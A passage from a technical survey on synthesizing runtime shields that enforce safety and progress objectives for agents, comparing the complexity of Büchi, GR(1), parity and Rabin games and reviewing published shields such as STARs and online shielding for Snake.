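Later results are less clear-cut. In *Quantitative Strategy Templates*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) combined a bound on the long-run average payoff with a set of positions that the agent may visit only finitely often. They used 245 game graphs with up to 500,000 positions and chose 25%, 50% or 75% of the positions at random for this set. Their tool missed part of the winning region in 68 of the 735 cases (about 9%). When they added such sets one after another, the tool was up to about 10,000 times as fast as a complete algorithm that started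 afresh each time, although it could be slower on very easy games. In *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates*, Anand, Baier and colleagues (2026) extended templates to games in which both sides move at once and may have to randomize. They call the combination of templates "necessarily incomplete" but again found conflicts rare.

Most of these tests used random objectives or random faults. Rules that people write for one robot may conflict more often, because they tend to concern the same few places. Representing the whole specification as a single parity automaton avoids conflicts between templates altogether. The template for the resulting game then wins from the entire winning region, but the automaton may be much larger.

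### Putting a price on interference

Another approach is to measure how much a strategy restricts the agent. *Measuring Permissiveness in Parity Games* (2011) uses the average number or weight of the moves that a strategy blocks. Finding a winning strategy that minimizes this average is in both NP and coNP, which the paper proves by translating the problem into a mean-payoff parity game.

A shield can also balance interference against performance. Suppose the shield incurs a penalty of λ each time it changes the agent's action and 1 − λ for each turn of poor performance, where λ is between 0 and 1. The synthesis algorithm then looks for the shield with the lowest long-run average penalty. It treats the agent as an opponent that proposes the worst possible actions and the environment as random, which gives a stochastic mean-payoff game. This calculation requires the transition probabilities,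 which the guarantees of progress discussed so far do not.

The shield is a table with one entry for each combination of model state, proposed action and state of the automata that calculate the two costs. For the delivery robot, with five actions and three automaton states, the table has 8 million × 5 × 3 = 120 million entries. Computing it is harder than solving the robot's parity game, because even the October 2026 algorithms for stochastic mean-payoff games take quasi-polynomial time.

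A low average cost doesn't guarantee progress. In the game with home and depot, suppose that a turn at home costs 1 − λ and that the agent always proposes to wait. A shield that never interferes has an average cost of 1 − λ per turn. One that always sends the robot to the depot has a cost of λ + (1 − λ) = 1 every two turns, or 1/2 per turn. If λ is greater than 1/2, the shield with the lowest average cost lets the robot wait forever.

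Adding progress as a strict requirement leads to a mean-payoff parity game, in which a shield minimizes its average cost by delaying progress more and more. With λ = 0.6, a shield that sends the robot to the depot on every k-th turn at home has an average cost of (0.4k + 0.6)/(k + 1) per turn, which is 0.5 for k = 1, 0.418 for k = 10 and 0.402 for k = 100. A shield can bring the average down to exactly 0.4 by doubling the waiting time after each visit, but it needs unlimited memory to count the turns.

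Dantam and Mayr (2026) determine how much memory strategies need in mean-payoff-parity games, in *Mean-Payoff-Parity and Lifting Strategies from MDPs to 2-Player Stochastic Games*. If the average payoff must only be at least zero, optimal strategies can need infinite memory. If it must be strictly positive, finite memory is enough, but a deterministic strategy may need exponentially many memory states. A randomized strategy needs at most as many memory states as there are even priorities.

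Some numerical limits are much easier to handle. For games in which an energy level must never fall below zero, Anand and colleagues mark each move with the lowest level at which the agent may take it. This is a safety condition, so the marks capture every winning strategy. Computing them takes O(N × E × W) time, where W is the most energy one move can add or use. Their games have no upper limit on the energy level, but the same idea works for the robot's battery. A move is safe for the battery if the charge is at least one more than the distance from the next cell to the nearest depot. For the collision and charge rules, the shield can compare the current charge with this minimum instead of storing a separate entry for each battery level, which reduces the 8 million model states to 400 × 400 = 160,000.

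## How much is saved by a simpler kind of objective?

An energy limit is easy to enforce because it is a safety condition. The time needed to solve the game for the rest of a specification also depends on the kind of objective. The table lists the kinds from fastest to slowest to solve, for a game with N positions and E moves that already includes the automaton. *Conditionally Optimal Algorithms for Generalized Büchi Games* (Chatterjee, Dvořák and colleagues, 2016) gives the bounds in the first four rows.

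| Objective | The agent's side wins if | Cost of solving the game |
|---|---|---|
| Safety or reachability | the play never visits a bad position, or visits a target at least once | O(E) |
| Büchi | the play visits a target infinitely often | O(N²) |
| Generalized Büchi | the play visits each of k targets infinitely often | O(k × N²) |
| GR(1) | the play visits each of g goals infinitely often, provided that each of a assumptions holds infinitely often | O(a × g × N^2.5) |
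| Parity | the highest priority seen infinitely often is even | O(N^(log d + 6)) |
| Rabin | for one of k pairs of sets, the play visits the first only finitely often and the second infinitely often | NP-complete |
| Muller | the set of positions seen infinitely often satisfies a given formula | PSPACE-complete |

Each objective is a special case of the next, though some games have to grow a little to make it one.

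### One backward pass or several

A game with six positions, two of them depots, is enough to follow the first two rows.

| Position | Depot | Who moves | Possible next positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | no | agent | q or s |
| q | no | environment | r or s |
| r | no | agent | r or t |
| s | yes | agent | p |
| t | yes | environment | p or u |
| u | no | agent | u |

For reachability, the algorithm computes the attractor of the depots, which is the set of positions from which the agent's side can force a visit to a depot. It starts with s and t and works backwards in passes. Each pass adds the positions where the agent moves and at least one move leads into the set, and the positions where the environment moves and every move leads into the set.

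The first pass adds p, which has a move to s, and r, which has a move to t. It can't add q yet, because the environment could move from q to r. The second pass adds q, since r is now in the set. The third adds nothing, so the attractor contains every position except u.

A program can do this in O(E) time. For each environment position, it keeps a count of the moves that still lead outside the set and lowers the count whenever one of the next positions joins the set, so it processes each move only once. The backward pass for safety games is the same computation with the roles swapped.

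For a Büchi objective, the agent has to visit depots again and again, and one attractor is not enough. From r, the agent can reach the depot t, but the environment can then move to u, from which no depot is reachable. The algorithm therefore repeats the attractor computation in an outer loop:

1. The attractor of s and t leaves out only u. The environment can also force the play from t into u, so the algorithm removes both positions.
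2. In the remaining game, s is the only depot. Its attractor contains s and p. It does not contain r, where the agent can now only stay, or q, from which the environment can move to r. The algorithm removes q and r.
3. The attractor of s now contains both remaining positions, so the algorithm stops.

The agent wins from p and s by always moving from p to s. Every round except the last removes at least one position, so this method takes at most O(N × E) time. A more refined method takes O(N²) time.

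The delivery robot's game is far from this worst case. The first round removes the positions with too little charge to reach a depot, and the second removes no more. With 480 million combinations of action and response, the two rounds take on the order of a billion steps, while N² is 5.8 × 10^14.

With k depots, the automaton can check them in order, which multiplies the number of positions by about k and the bound by k². Alternatively, one can keep the smaller graph and compute one attractor per depot in every round. Chatterjee and colleagues' bound for this second method grows in proportion to k, so for ten depots it is lower by a factor of ten. The finished strategy must still store which depot comes next.

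Replacing the opponent by chance raises the best known time bound for some objectives and lowers it for others. For reaching a target with probability one in a Markov decision process, Chatterjee and colleagues report a best time bound of O(min(N², E^1.5)), compared with O(E) for games. But generalized Büchi objectives with about as many targets as positions take O(N²) time in a dense Markov decision process, while the known game algorithms take about N³.

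### GR(1): progress that depends on the environment

If the cart may stand still, it can park on depot A forever, and the robot has no winning strategy. GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1, allows the specification to assume that this won't happen. It has initial conditions and safety rules for both sides, plus a progress condition of the form

(G F p₁ ∧ … ∧ G F p_a) → (G F q₁ ∧ … ∧ G F q_g)

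where the p's are assumptions about the environment and the q's are goals for the agent. Piterman, Pnueli and Sa'ar introduced a synthesis method for this fragment in 2006, and Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, give the full account.

For the robot, the cart's safety rules are that in each turn it stays or moves to a neighbouring cell and that it never drives into the robot. The robot's are G ¬collision and G ¬flat. The progress condition is

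G F cartMoved → (G F depotA ∧ G F depotB)

where cartMoved means that the cart changed cells in the last turn. This one assumption is enough, because the robot can wait without using charge until the cart moves out of its way.

The algorithm adds a third loop to the two for Büchi objectives. Let pre(S) be the set of positions from which the agent's side can force the next position to be in S. For each goal j, the algorithm computes

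Z_j = νZ_j. μY. ⋃_i νX. (q_j ∩ pre(Z_(j+1))) ∪ pre(Y) ∪ (¬p_i ∩ pre(X))

where the goal after the last one is the first. The sign ν means "start with all positions and shrink the set until it stops changing", and μ means "start with none and grow it". The three sets have different jobs:

- Z_j, the outer set, contains the positions from which the agent can reach goal j and then continue with goal j + 1, and so on forever.
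- Y, the middle set, grows outwards from goal j like an attractor, so each pass adds positions that are one step further away.
- X, the inner set, adds positions where the agent may get stuck, but only while some assumption p_i fails.

Suppose the robot is next to depot A and the cart is parked on the depot. A plain attractor would never add this position, because the cart can stay there. The inner loop does add it, because the robot can wait. While the cart stays, cartMoved is false and the play remains in X. If the cart leaves, the robot can drive into the depot. If the cart stays forever, it breaks the assumption and the robot wins by default.

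The strategy follows from the stored sets. It tracks which goal is due, moves to successively earlier layers of Y until it reaches that goal, and then switches to the next one. Where it can't get closer to the goal, it stays in X.

The algorithm has three nested loops with up to N passes each. It needs only O(a × g × N²) symbolic steps, rather than a number proportional to N³, because it starts each loop from earlier results instead of from scratch. Each symbolic step computes pre for a whole set of positions, usually stored as a binary decision diagram. A program that handles positions one at a time takes O(a × g × N × E) time. Bloem and colleagues note that the 2006 paper gave a higher figure because its analysis was inaccurate.

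The wording of the specification affects this bound. Defining cartMoved adds one bit to the robot's model, which doubles it to 16 million states. One could avoid the bit by equivalently assuming, for each of the 400 cells, that the cart is outside it infinitely often. Halving the number of states divides N² by 4, but the number of assumptions rises from 1 to 400, so the product a × g × N² is 100 times as large.

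### When the environment breaks its promise

If the objective is a plain implication from assumptions to guarantees, a controller can satisfy it by making an assumption fail. In an example from Bloem and colleagues, the environment is assumed to keep x always true and to allow x and y to be equal infinitely often. The controller must guarantee that y always equals x and that y is false infinitely often. It can't meet both guarantees when x is always true, but it can satisfy the implication by always setting y to the opposite of x. This violates its own safety guarantee and makes the environment's second assumption false.

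Bloem and colleagues therefore prefer a strict reading, in which the controller must satisfy its safety rules for as long as the environment satisfies its own. Under this reading, the example has no solution, which alerts the user to the problem. In the robot's case, if the cart breaks down on depot A, the shield no longer has to ensure any deliveries but still has to prevent collisions.

Under the strict reading, a controller can still make an assumption fail using only legal moves. A robot that could box the cart in would satisfy its specification without delivering anything. A single robot can't do that on this grid, because every cell has at least two neighbours.

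### What fits into GR(1)

The request rule G (request → F grant) fits GR(1) after it is rewritten as "infinitely often, no request is waiting". Any rule for which someone can supply a deterministic Büchi automaton also fits. GR(1) synthesis takes these automata as input, so it skips both exponential translation steps, but the game can still grow by the product of their state counts. Ten clients with one rule each add ten bits of state, which makes the game up to 1,024 times as large.

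GR(1) can't express a conjunction of several conditional rules G F p → G F q, each with its own p and q. This rules out even a small extension of the robot's task, such as "visit both depots again and again, and from some point on stay out of cell 17". The second part is the conditional rule "if the robot is in cell 17 infinitely often, then false", which GR(1) can't combine with the unconditional goals. As a parity objective, the extended task needs only three priorities.

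### The bus arbiter

Bloem and colleagues tested the method on an arbiter for the AMBA AHB, a standard on-chip bus that connects up to 16 masters, such as processor cores, to memory and other devices. The arbiter decides which master may use the bus. The specification has four groups of assumptions and eleven groups of guarantees. One guarantee is that no new access starts during a locked burst of four transfers. Another is that each master infinitely often either has the bus or isn't requesting it.

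Synthesis took a few seconds for two masters, about an hour and a half for ten, and 21 hours for twelve. Computing the winning region took only a small fraction of that time. Most of it was spent constructing the strategy, mainly on reordering the decision diagrams to keep them small. The circuit for ten masters was about a hundred times as large as a hand-designed one, whose size hardly depends on the number of masters.

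Much of the computation was due to details of the formulation. Adding one variable for the request signal of the master that currently has the bus let the tool handle considerably more masters. In *Synthesis of AMBA AHB from Formal Specification* (2010), Godhal, Chatterjee and Henzinger wrote a more complete and compact version, which Bloem and colleagues say is also faster to synthesize. *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016) later synthesized the arbiter efficiently and again found that the diagrams need reordering while the tool constructs the strategy.

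These times are for 2011 software on a problem without a separate environment model. The split between the two stages is the relevant part for a shield, because a polynomial bound on solving the game is little help in predicting the time needed to write down the strategy.

### Deadlines instead of "eventually"

Replacing "eventually" with "within k steps" turns a liveness rule into a safety rule, because a missed deadline can be detected at a specific step. A single backward pass then solves the game, but each position has to include the number of steps left, which multiplies the number of positions by up to k.

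Suppose the robot must reach each depot within 200 steps of reaching the previous one. The game then grows from 24 million positions to 4.8 billion, with up to 96 billion combinations of action and response. The Büchi algorithm needed two rounds on 480 million combinations, so the simpler objective takes about 100 times as much work here.

When several rules have separate deadlines, each needs its own counter, and the numbers of possible counter values multiply. If each of ten clients has to get a grant within 200 steps of its request, there are up to 201^10, or about 10^23, combinations of counter values. Without the deadlines, it was enough to track which clients were waiting, which takes only 1,024 combinations.

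For a single deadline, the shield can store one number per position instead of the large game, as with the counters of Bernet and colleagues. The number is the pass in which the position joins the attractor, and it equals the number of steps the agent's side needs to reach the goal from there in the worst case. If the deadline is 200 steps, a program can drop every position whose number exceeds 200 and repeat the computation until no more drop out.

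The loss from using a deadline depends on k. If the cart must move every turn, as in the original rules, the robot needs 38 moves and at most one wait to get from one depot to the other.

- With k = 200, the agent has 161 steps to spare on each trip, and the winning region stays the same.
- With k = 50, it has 11. A robot that starts with little charge and has to recharge at the wrong depot first may need 56 moves, so some positions that win without a deadline now lose.
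- With k = 30, no shield exists.

If the cart may stand still, no k is large enough. The cart can sit on depot A for k steps and then move on, which satisfies the GR(1) assumption but makes the robot late. A deadline for the robot therefore requires one for the cart too, such as "it never stands still for more than ten turns in a row".

### Infinite objectives from finite formulas

Two recent logics keep the full range of LTL but build each formula from parts about finite runs. In *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, a finite-run formula φ comes with one of four prefixes:

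| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ∀φ | every finite beginning of the run satisfies φ |
| ∃φ | some finite beginning does |
| ∀∃φ | infinitely many do |
| ∃∀φ | all but finitely many do |

Formulas of this kind can be joined with "and", "or" and "not". In LTLf+, φ is an LTL formula on finite runs. In PPLTL+, it uses only operators that look back, such as "yesterday" and "since", and *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis* (2025) defines it as holding at the last step of the finite run. The robot's specification in PPLTL+ is therefore

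∀(¬collision ∧ ¬flat) ∧ ∀∃ depotA ∧ ∀∃ depotB

A synthesis algorithm can translate each φ into a deterministic automaton on finite words and run them all side by side. The objective ∀∃φ then means that φ's automaton is in a final state infinitely often. Tracking sets of states is enough to determinize automata on finite words, so the algorithm doesn't need Safra's trees.

Using LTLf+ doesn't lower the worst-case cost, because translating it into deterministic automata is already doubly exponential, as *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025) points out. Using PPLTL+ lowers the cost to singly exponential. An automaton for a formula about the past only has to store which subformulas held one step ago, so a formula of length n needs at most about 2^n states, and solving the resulting game doesn't add another exponential.

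The two logics can express the same objectives as LTL, so the second exponential reappears in the length of the formula. For example, the repeated-word property for 20-bit words has an LTL formula with fewer than 2,000 operators and propositions. Every deterministic automaton for this property has at least 2^(2^20) states, so a PPLTL+ formula for it must have a length of about a million. PPLTL+ therefore saves work for rules that people naturally state in terms of the past.

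### Rabin games and a refuted hypothesis

Direct translations from LTL often produce Rabin automata, and Emerson and Jutla proved in the late 1980s that Rabin games are NP-complete. The difficulty comes mainly from the number of pairs, k. One can turn a Rabin game into a parity game by recording an order of the pairs, which multiplies the number of positions by up to k!, or 2^O(k log k). With ten pairs, a game with 24 million positions can grow to as many as 8.7 × 10^13. *Rabin Games and Colourful Universal Trees* (2024) presents an algorithm that avoids building the parity game and needs only polynomial memory, although its running time is still exponential in k.

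Casares, Pilipczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and tight complexity lower bounds for solving Rabin games*, proved that no algorithm solves Rabin games in time 2^o(k log k) × N^O(1) if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds, which suggests that the factor k! is unavoidable. Calude and colleagues had shown this earlier with a more complicated proof. The new proof uses the problem of ordering k items under given constraints, and it yields similar bounds for Muller games.

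The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of clauses with three literals each. Under the hypothesis, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c > 0. Under a strong form, no algorithm stays substantially below 2^n, the time to try every assignment, as the clauses get longer.

In October 2026, AI systems refuted both forms. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input. OpenAI announced its own on October 26. According to Fortnow, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), it takes time

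2^O(n × log log n / √(log n))

up to a polynomial factor, for any fixed clause length. Both companies also have computer-checked proofs.

The theorem of Casares and colleagues is still correct, but its premise is false, so it no longer rules out a faster algorithm for Rabin games, though such an algorithm may not exist. Fortnow stresses that consequences of a false hypothesis can still be true, and that the new algorithm doesn't carry over to NP problems in general, because translating them into 3-SAT can add too many variables. Rabin games also remain NP-complete. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch suggests replacing the premise with the weaker hypothesis that, for some c between 0 and 1, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time O(2^(n^c)). This would still imply that Rabin games take more than quasi-polynomial time, though with a weaker bound.

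The refutation affects only one of the two conditional bounds that Chatterjee and colleagues proved for generalized Büchi games. The bound for dense graphs assumes that no "combinatorial" algorithm, one that avoids fast matrix multiplication, can multiply Boolean N × N matrices in substantially less than N³ steps. This assumption has no known connection to the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

If the orthogonal vectors conjecture is true, the bound for sparse graphs implies that the basic algorithm is essentially optimal when each target has only a few positions. The orthogonal vectors problem is to take two lists of bit vectors and find one vector from each such that the two have no 1 in the same place. The conjecture is that no algorithm does this substantially faster than comparing all pairs. The strong hypothesis implies the conjecture and was a main reason to believe it. The refutation of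 that hypothesis removes this support but doesn't show that the conjecture is false.

The doubly exponential lower bound for LTL synthesis follows from the time hierarchy theorem, so it does not depend on any hypothesis about 3-SAT.

Synthesis tools do not get faster either. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the parameters in OpenAI's paper that the new algorithm tries all assignments on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits into a computer's memory. Practical solvers use conflict-driven clause learning, which derives a new clause from each dead end to avoid repeating it. Fortnow predicts in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that no version of the new algorithm will ever beat this method.

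## What has limited the shields that have been built?

Few published shields enforce progress, and few of the papers on them report how long synthesis took. Anand and colleagues built STARs (Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields) for policies that are already trained. STARs can enforce any omega-regular objective, using strategy templates that mark the agent's moves as unsafe, co-live or part of a live group.

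### How STARs pushes a policy towards progress

A trained policy often gives each action a probability, and STARs changes these probabilities at every step:

- It sets the probability of every unsafe action to zero.
- For each live group, it counts the agent's visits to the group's starting positions since the agent last took a move from the group. It adds γ times this count to the probability of the group's moves.
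- For each co-live move, it subtracts γ times the number of times the agent has taken that move.

The number γ is the enforcement parameter. STARs then rescales the results so that they add up to 1, sets every probability at or below a small threshold θ to zero, and rescales again.

Take the game with the two positions home and depot, and suppose the policy waits at home with probability 0.9 and goes to the depot with probability 0.1. The live group contains only the move to the depot. After k waits in a row, the probability of another wait is 0.9/(1 + γk), unless that is at or below the threshold. With θ = 0.05, this gives:

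| Waits so far | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.1 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Most waits possible | 1,700 | 170 | 17 |

The threshold guarantees progress by setting a deadline, which the template lacks. Unlike the cap K in bounded synthesis, this deadline doesn't make the game larger, and the user can change it while the agent runs, for example by raising γ when the battery is low.

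Each deadline covers only one live group. If n groups lie between the agent and its goal, a policy that keeps turning back can use up each group's allowance many times. The argument in Anand and colleagues' proof implies that the longest possible delay grows like K^n, where K = (1/θ − 1)/γ limits the count for one group. With θ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, K is 190. The delivery robot can have 38 groups ahead of it, so its longest possible delay is on the order of 190^38, or about 4 × 10^86 steps. Real delays should be far shorter because a trained policy isn't trying to cause them, but with a low γ the guarantee alone is of little practical use.

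The template depends only on the graph of possible transitions, not on the rewards or the policy, so one template works for every policy on the same graph. At run time, the shield only has to read the policy's current probabilities, update a few counters and rescale.

When a new objective arrives, the program computes a template for it and combines it with the existing templates while the agent runs. If an action fails permanently, the program marks it as unsafe and resolves any conflicts. If the failure is temporary, the program ignores the action until it works again.

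The guarantee holds after an update only if the agent is then in the new winning region. Suppose depot B closes while the delivery robot is 8 moves from B and 30 from A, with 12 levels of charge. The robot can no longer reach an open depot, however fast the program recomputes the shield. Anand and colleagues note that most robots can retrace their path, so a new recurring goal usually doesn't shrink the winning region. But the delivery robot can't always retrace its path, because it can recharge only at the depots.

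### What the STARs experiments measured

Anand and colleagues tested STARs on 383 randomly generated grids with walls, from 5 × 5 to 13 × 13 cells. For each grid, they computed a policy that maximizes the average reward. They then required the robot to visit a certain region repeatedly, and measured its visits and reward over 100,000 steps. The rewards were far from this region in 189 grids and close to it in 194.

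Raising γ led to more visits and less reward, and the effect was stronger when the rewards were far away. Anand and colleagues also tried a naive method that only makes the policy more random. At a similar average reward, the robot visited the region much more often with STARs than with the naive method.

The largest grid has 169 cells, compared with the 8 million states of the delivery robot's model. The objective needs only two priorities. Anand and colleagues limited the grid size "due to resource constraints" but don't name the resource. They report neither synthesis times nor the delay per step.

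Computing the templates probably didn't limit the grids to 13 × 13. For a recurring goal, this takes O(N × E) time, or about a million steps for 169 cells with four actions each. Finding the best policy for each grid and simulating 100,000 steps for every setting probably took much longer. So the cap doesn't show how large a model STARs can handle.

These objectives are also easy to satisfy. If the robot can reach every cell from every other and its policy gives every action a nonzero probability, it visits the region infinitely often with probability one even without a shield. Anand and colleagues note this and add that such visits are extremely rare in practice. On grids like these, the shield mainly makes the visits more frequent.

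A second test used LunarLander, a standard simulation in which an agent lands a spacecraft. The trained policy landed safely but not necessarily on the landing pad. Anand and colleagues divided the continuous state space into a grid and used STARs to require a landing on the pad. They published recordings of this test but no measurements.

### Shields that keep progress possible

Georgescu and colleagues built a shield that removes dead ends without forcing the agent to make progress, and tried it on two small models with GR(1) specifications. In the first, a controller must pump water out of a mine when the water level is high, but never when methane is present. The basic specification uses three true-or-false signals. The second is the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must not run out of oxygen. Oxygen goes up to 64 and depth up to 92, giving about 6,000 combinations.

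Georgescu and colleagues don't report synthesis times, and neither the mine model nor the Seaquest model was large enough to make synthesis difficult. The fixed shields failed because their assumptions were wrong. The mine's specification assumed that high water and methane never occur together. When they did, a fixed shield enforcing both the pumping rule and the methane rule failed in every test run. The adaptive shield weakened the pumping rule to apply only when there is no methane, so it satisfied the repaired specification every time. In Seaquest, oxygen began to fall twice as fast once it reached 48, and the repair had to give up two of the goals for rescuing divers.

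Their program repairs a specification by alternating between a learner that proposes weaker rules and a GR(1) solver that checks whether a controller exists. They expect this loop to become a bottleneck for large specifications or frequent repairs, although GR(1) synthesis itself is efficient.

Assumptions about progress are harder to monitor. To guarantee that high water always clears eventually, the specification has to assume that methane is absent for two steps in a row infinitely often. No finite run can violate this assumption, so if methane persists for a long time, the monitor can only issue a warning.

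*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (2026) describes a shield for AI agents that operate software tools. The algorithm starts by permitting every action in every state, then removes state-action pairs one at a time until the certified risk of reaching an unsafe state within 16 steps is at most 10%. Where possible, it chooses removals that keep the goal reachable. On a benchmark with 49 abstract states, synthesis took a few seconds on one processor core. The agent may always halt, so it never runs out of permitted actions, but an agent that halts immediately never reaches the goal.

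In the tests in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, only the reward of 1 point for reaching the goal encourages the agent to make progress. An agent shielded from a pursuing adversary quickly learned to reach the goal, but nothing guaranteed that it would.

### Looking a few steps ahead

A shield can avoid analysing the whole model by considering only the near future. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) tests this on a two-player version of Snake. A snake can change direction only at crossings, so the shield has time to compute while the snake moves along a corridor. It models the next crossing, all the positions the other snake could be in by the time the snake arrives, and a fixed number of steps afterwards. For each direction, it computes the lowest achievable probability of a collision within those steps, and blocks directions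 that are too risky compared with the safest one.

| Steps ahead | Computation time |
|---|---|
| up to 17 | always under 1 second |
| 20 | under 1 second on average, about 3 seconds at worst |
| close to 30 | more than 10 seconds on average, minutes at worst |

The computation time grew exponentially with the number of steps, but increasing the snakes' length from 10 to 15 made little difference. Könighofer and colleagues can't give a worst-case limit on this time, so the snake may reach the crossing before the shield has finished. They therefore recommend the method only if the agent can wait. If the agent had to decide at every step, the shield would have almost no time to compute.

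Earlier probabilistic shields were computed in advance. Könighofer and colleagues compare their computation times with those of a shield that Jansen and colleagues presented in 2020 for a similar game with four adversaries. Computing that shield took about six hours on a laptop, although it covered only 10 steps ahead. The computation considered a single adversary, and the results for all four were combined during the game. Könighofer and colleagues estimate that computing their own shield in advance for nearly 30 steps would take days, because the snake has to decide in thousands of situations.

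The delay remains after training, because the agent still needs the shield. One agent trained with a shield won 906 of 1,000 games with it but only 698 without it. An agent trained without a shield won 870 games on its own, perhaps because it had learned from its collisions.

Looking a few steps ahead can't by itself guarantee progress. Suppose the delivery robot is 19 moves from both depots and has 18 levels of charge. The battery can't run flat within 17 steps, so a shield that looks 17 steps ahead only has to keep the robot away from the cart, even though the robot can never reach a depot again. Even when a depot is close, a shield that only checks whether the robot can reach it within the horizon would let the robot put off the visit forever.

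A position's rank is the number of moves still needed to reach the goal. The method could guarantee progress if the shield had these ranks and forced the rank to fall by a deadline. In general, computing the ranks requires solving the game on the whole model, which the method was meant to avoid. The delivery robot is an exception, because a simple formula gives its distance to each depot.

### Infinitely many values

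Some specifications refer to quantities such as speeds, which can take infinitely many values. *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (2024) uses an extension of LTL that replaces propositions with conditions such as y ≤ x. A position in the resulting game may have infinitely many next positions (*Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, 2025), so a program cannot list them all.

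*From Realizability Modulo Theories to Synthesis Modulo Theories Part 1* (2023) translates the specification into an ordinary LTL formula that has a controller exactly when the original does. For example, the original specification might contain the conditions y ≤ x and y ≥ 10, where the environment sets the speed limit x and the controller chooses the speed y.

- If x is at least 10, the controller can make both conditions true or only one of them, but it can't make both false.
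- If x is below 10, it can make one condition true or both false, but it can't make both true.

Only whether x is at least 10 matters, so the translated formula needs just one proposition for the environment, two for the controller, and a rule that excludes the impossible combination in each case.

With k conditions, there are 2^k combinations of truth values. Each case corresponds to a non-empty set of combinations that the controller can choose from, so there can be up to 2^(2^k) − 1 cases. The infinite data no longer enlarges the model, but it can make the formula longer, and LTL synthesis takes time doubly exponential in the formula's length.

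The translation keeps operators such as "eventually", so in principle it also works for liveness. But each condition compares values at a single step, so the format can't directly express the rule that a move lowers the battery level by one, which compares values at two steps.

### Progress in continuous systems

Dividing a continuous state space into cells can create loops in which progress never comes. *Symbolic Control for Stochastic Systems via Finite Parity Games* uses random noise in the system to deal with these. For each cell and control input, it computes two sets:

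- the cells that the system might enter next
- the cells that it enters with positive probability from every point of the current cell

For safety, the controller has to be prepared for every cell in the first set. For progress, it can rely on the second set, because if the system keeps returning to the same cell, the noise will eventually take it to each cell in that set with probability one. STARs would need the same combination of over- and under-approximation for continuous systems, but this method computes a single controller, which leaves an agent no freedom.

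If a program builds the game explicitly, the number of positions can grow like the square of the number of cells. With 20 cells per dimension, this gives:

| Dimensions | Cells | Positions, up to about |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 160,000 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 64 million |
| 4 | 160,000 | 2.6 × 10^10 |
| 6 | 64 million | 4.1 × 10^15 |

A program can avoid the square by generating the extra positions only when it needs them. *Abstraction-based Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Omega-Regular Objectives* (2020) limits the number of cells by starting with a coarse division and refining it where the specification requires. Such methods can take much longer to solve the game in the worst case. *Symbolic Control* gives a worst-case time of 2 to the power of the number of cells for one of them, and a quasi-polynomial bound for its own method.

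Measured times depend on more than the number of cells, as Brorholt and colleagues' shields for the bouncing ball and the voltage converter showed. *Fast Symbolic Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games under Strong Transition Fairness* (2022) presents a parallel solver for omega-regular games, and its benchmarks include graphs with only 289 to 1,952 positions.

*Spatiotemporal Tubes based Controller Synthesis against Omega-Regular Specifications for Unknown Systems* (Bayezeed, Das and Jagtap, 2025) avoids both the cells and determinization. Its method chooses one path that reaches an accepting state of a nondeterministic Büchi automaton and then repeats a loop forever. It divides this path into tasks, each of which is to get from one place to another while avoiding certain regions. For each task, it constructs a tube made up of one moving interval per coordinate, and a formula for the control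 input keeps the system inside the tube.

The path can be chosen in advance because the controller is strong enough to counteract the disturbances. If, for example, a cart could park on a robot's next destination, the chosen path might become impossible to follow. Following a fixed path also leaves a learning agent little freedom, so the method is better suited to computing a controller than a shield.

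### Where the published shields stopped

| Shield | What it guarantees | Model | Time | First limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STARs, grid robot | recurring visits to a region | up to 169 cells | not reported | unspecified "resource constraints" |
| Seaquest | enough oxygen; progress stays possible | about 6,000 combinations of oxygen and depth | not reported | a wrong assumption about oxygen |
| Tool-using agent | limited risk over 16 steps | 49 states | a few seconds | not reported |
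| Snake, computed during play | limited collision risk in the near future | rebuilt for each crossing | under 1 second for 17 steps | the number of steps ahead |
| Jansen and colleagues, computed in advance | limited risk over 10 steps | one adversary at a time | about 6 hours | the number of situations to analyse |
| Brorholt and colleagues, three cars | safe distances | roughly 164 million combinations | less than 3% done after 12 hours | the size of the joint model |

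Where computation was clearly the limit, the cause was the size of the model or the number of steps the shield looked ahead. None of these tests was limited by the automaton or the number of priorities. But their specifications are short, and most consist of a single safety rule or a single recurring goal. A two-state automaton is enough for these, so the model was bound to be the larger factor.

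The choice of examples also biases the comparison. Researchers need experiments that finish, and a few rules are usually enough to demonstrate a new method. A shield that failed because its specification had forty rules would probably not be published. So these cases show that the model can be the main obstacle when the specification is short, but they provide little evidence about long specifications.

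### When the rules outgrow the model

Combining many rules can make the automaton larger than the model. Suppose a robot on a 13 × 13 grid serves k customers, each in a different cell. At most one customer requests a delivery in each turn, and every request must eventually lead to a visit. A model state consists of the robot's cell and the new request, if any, so the model has 169 × (k + 1) states. The automaton must track which customers are still waiting, which takes at least 2^k states.

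| Customers | Model states | Automaton states, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,014 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,859 | 1,024 |
| 11 | 2,028 | 2,048 |
| 15 | 2,704 | 32,768 |
| 20 | 3,549 | 1,048,576 |

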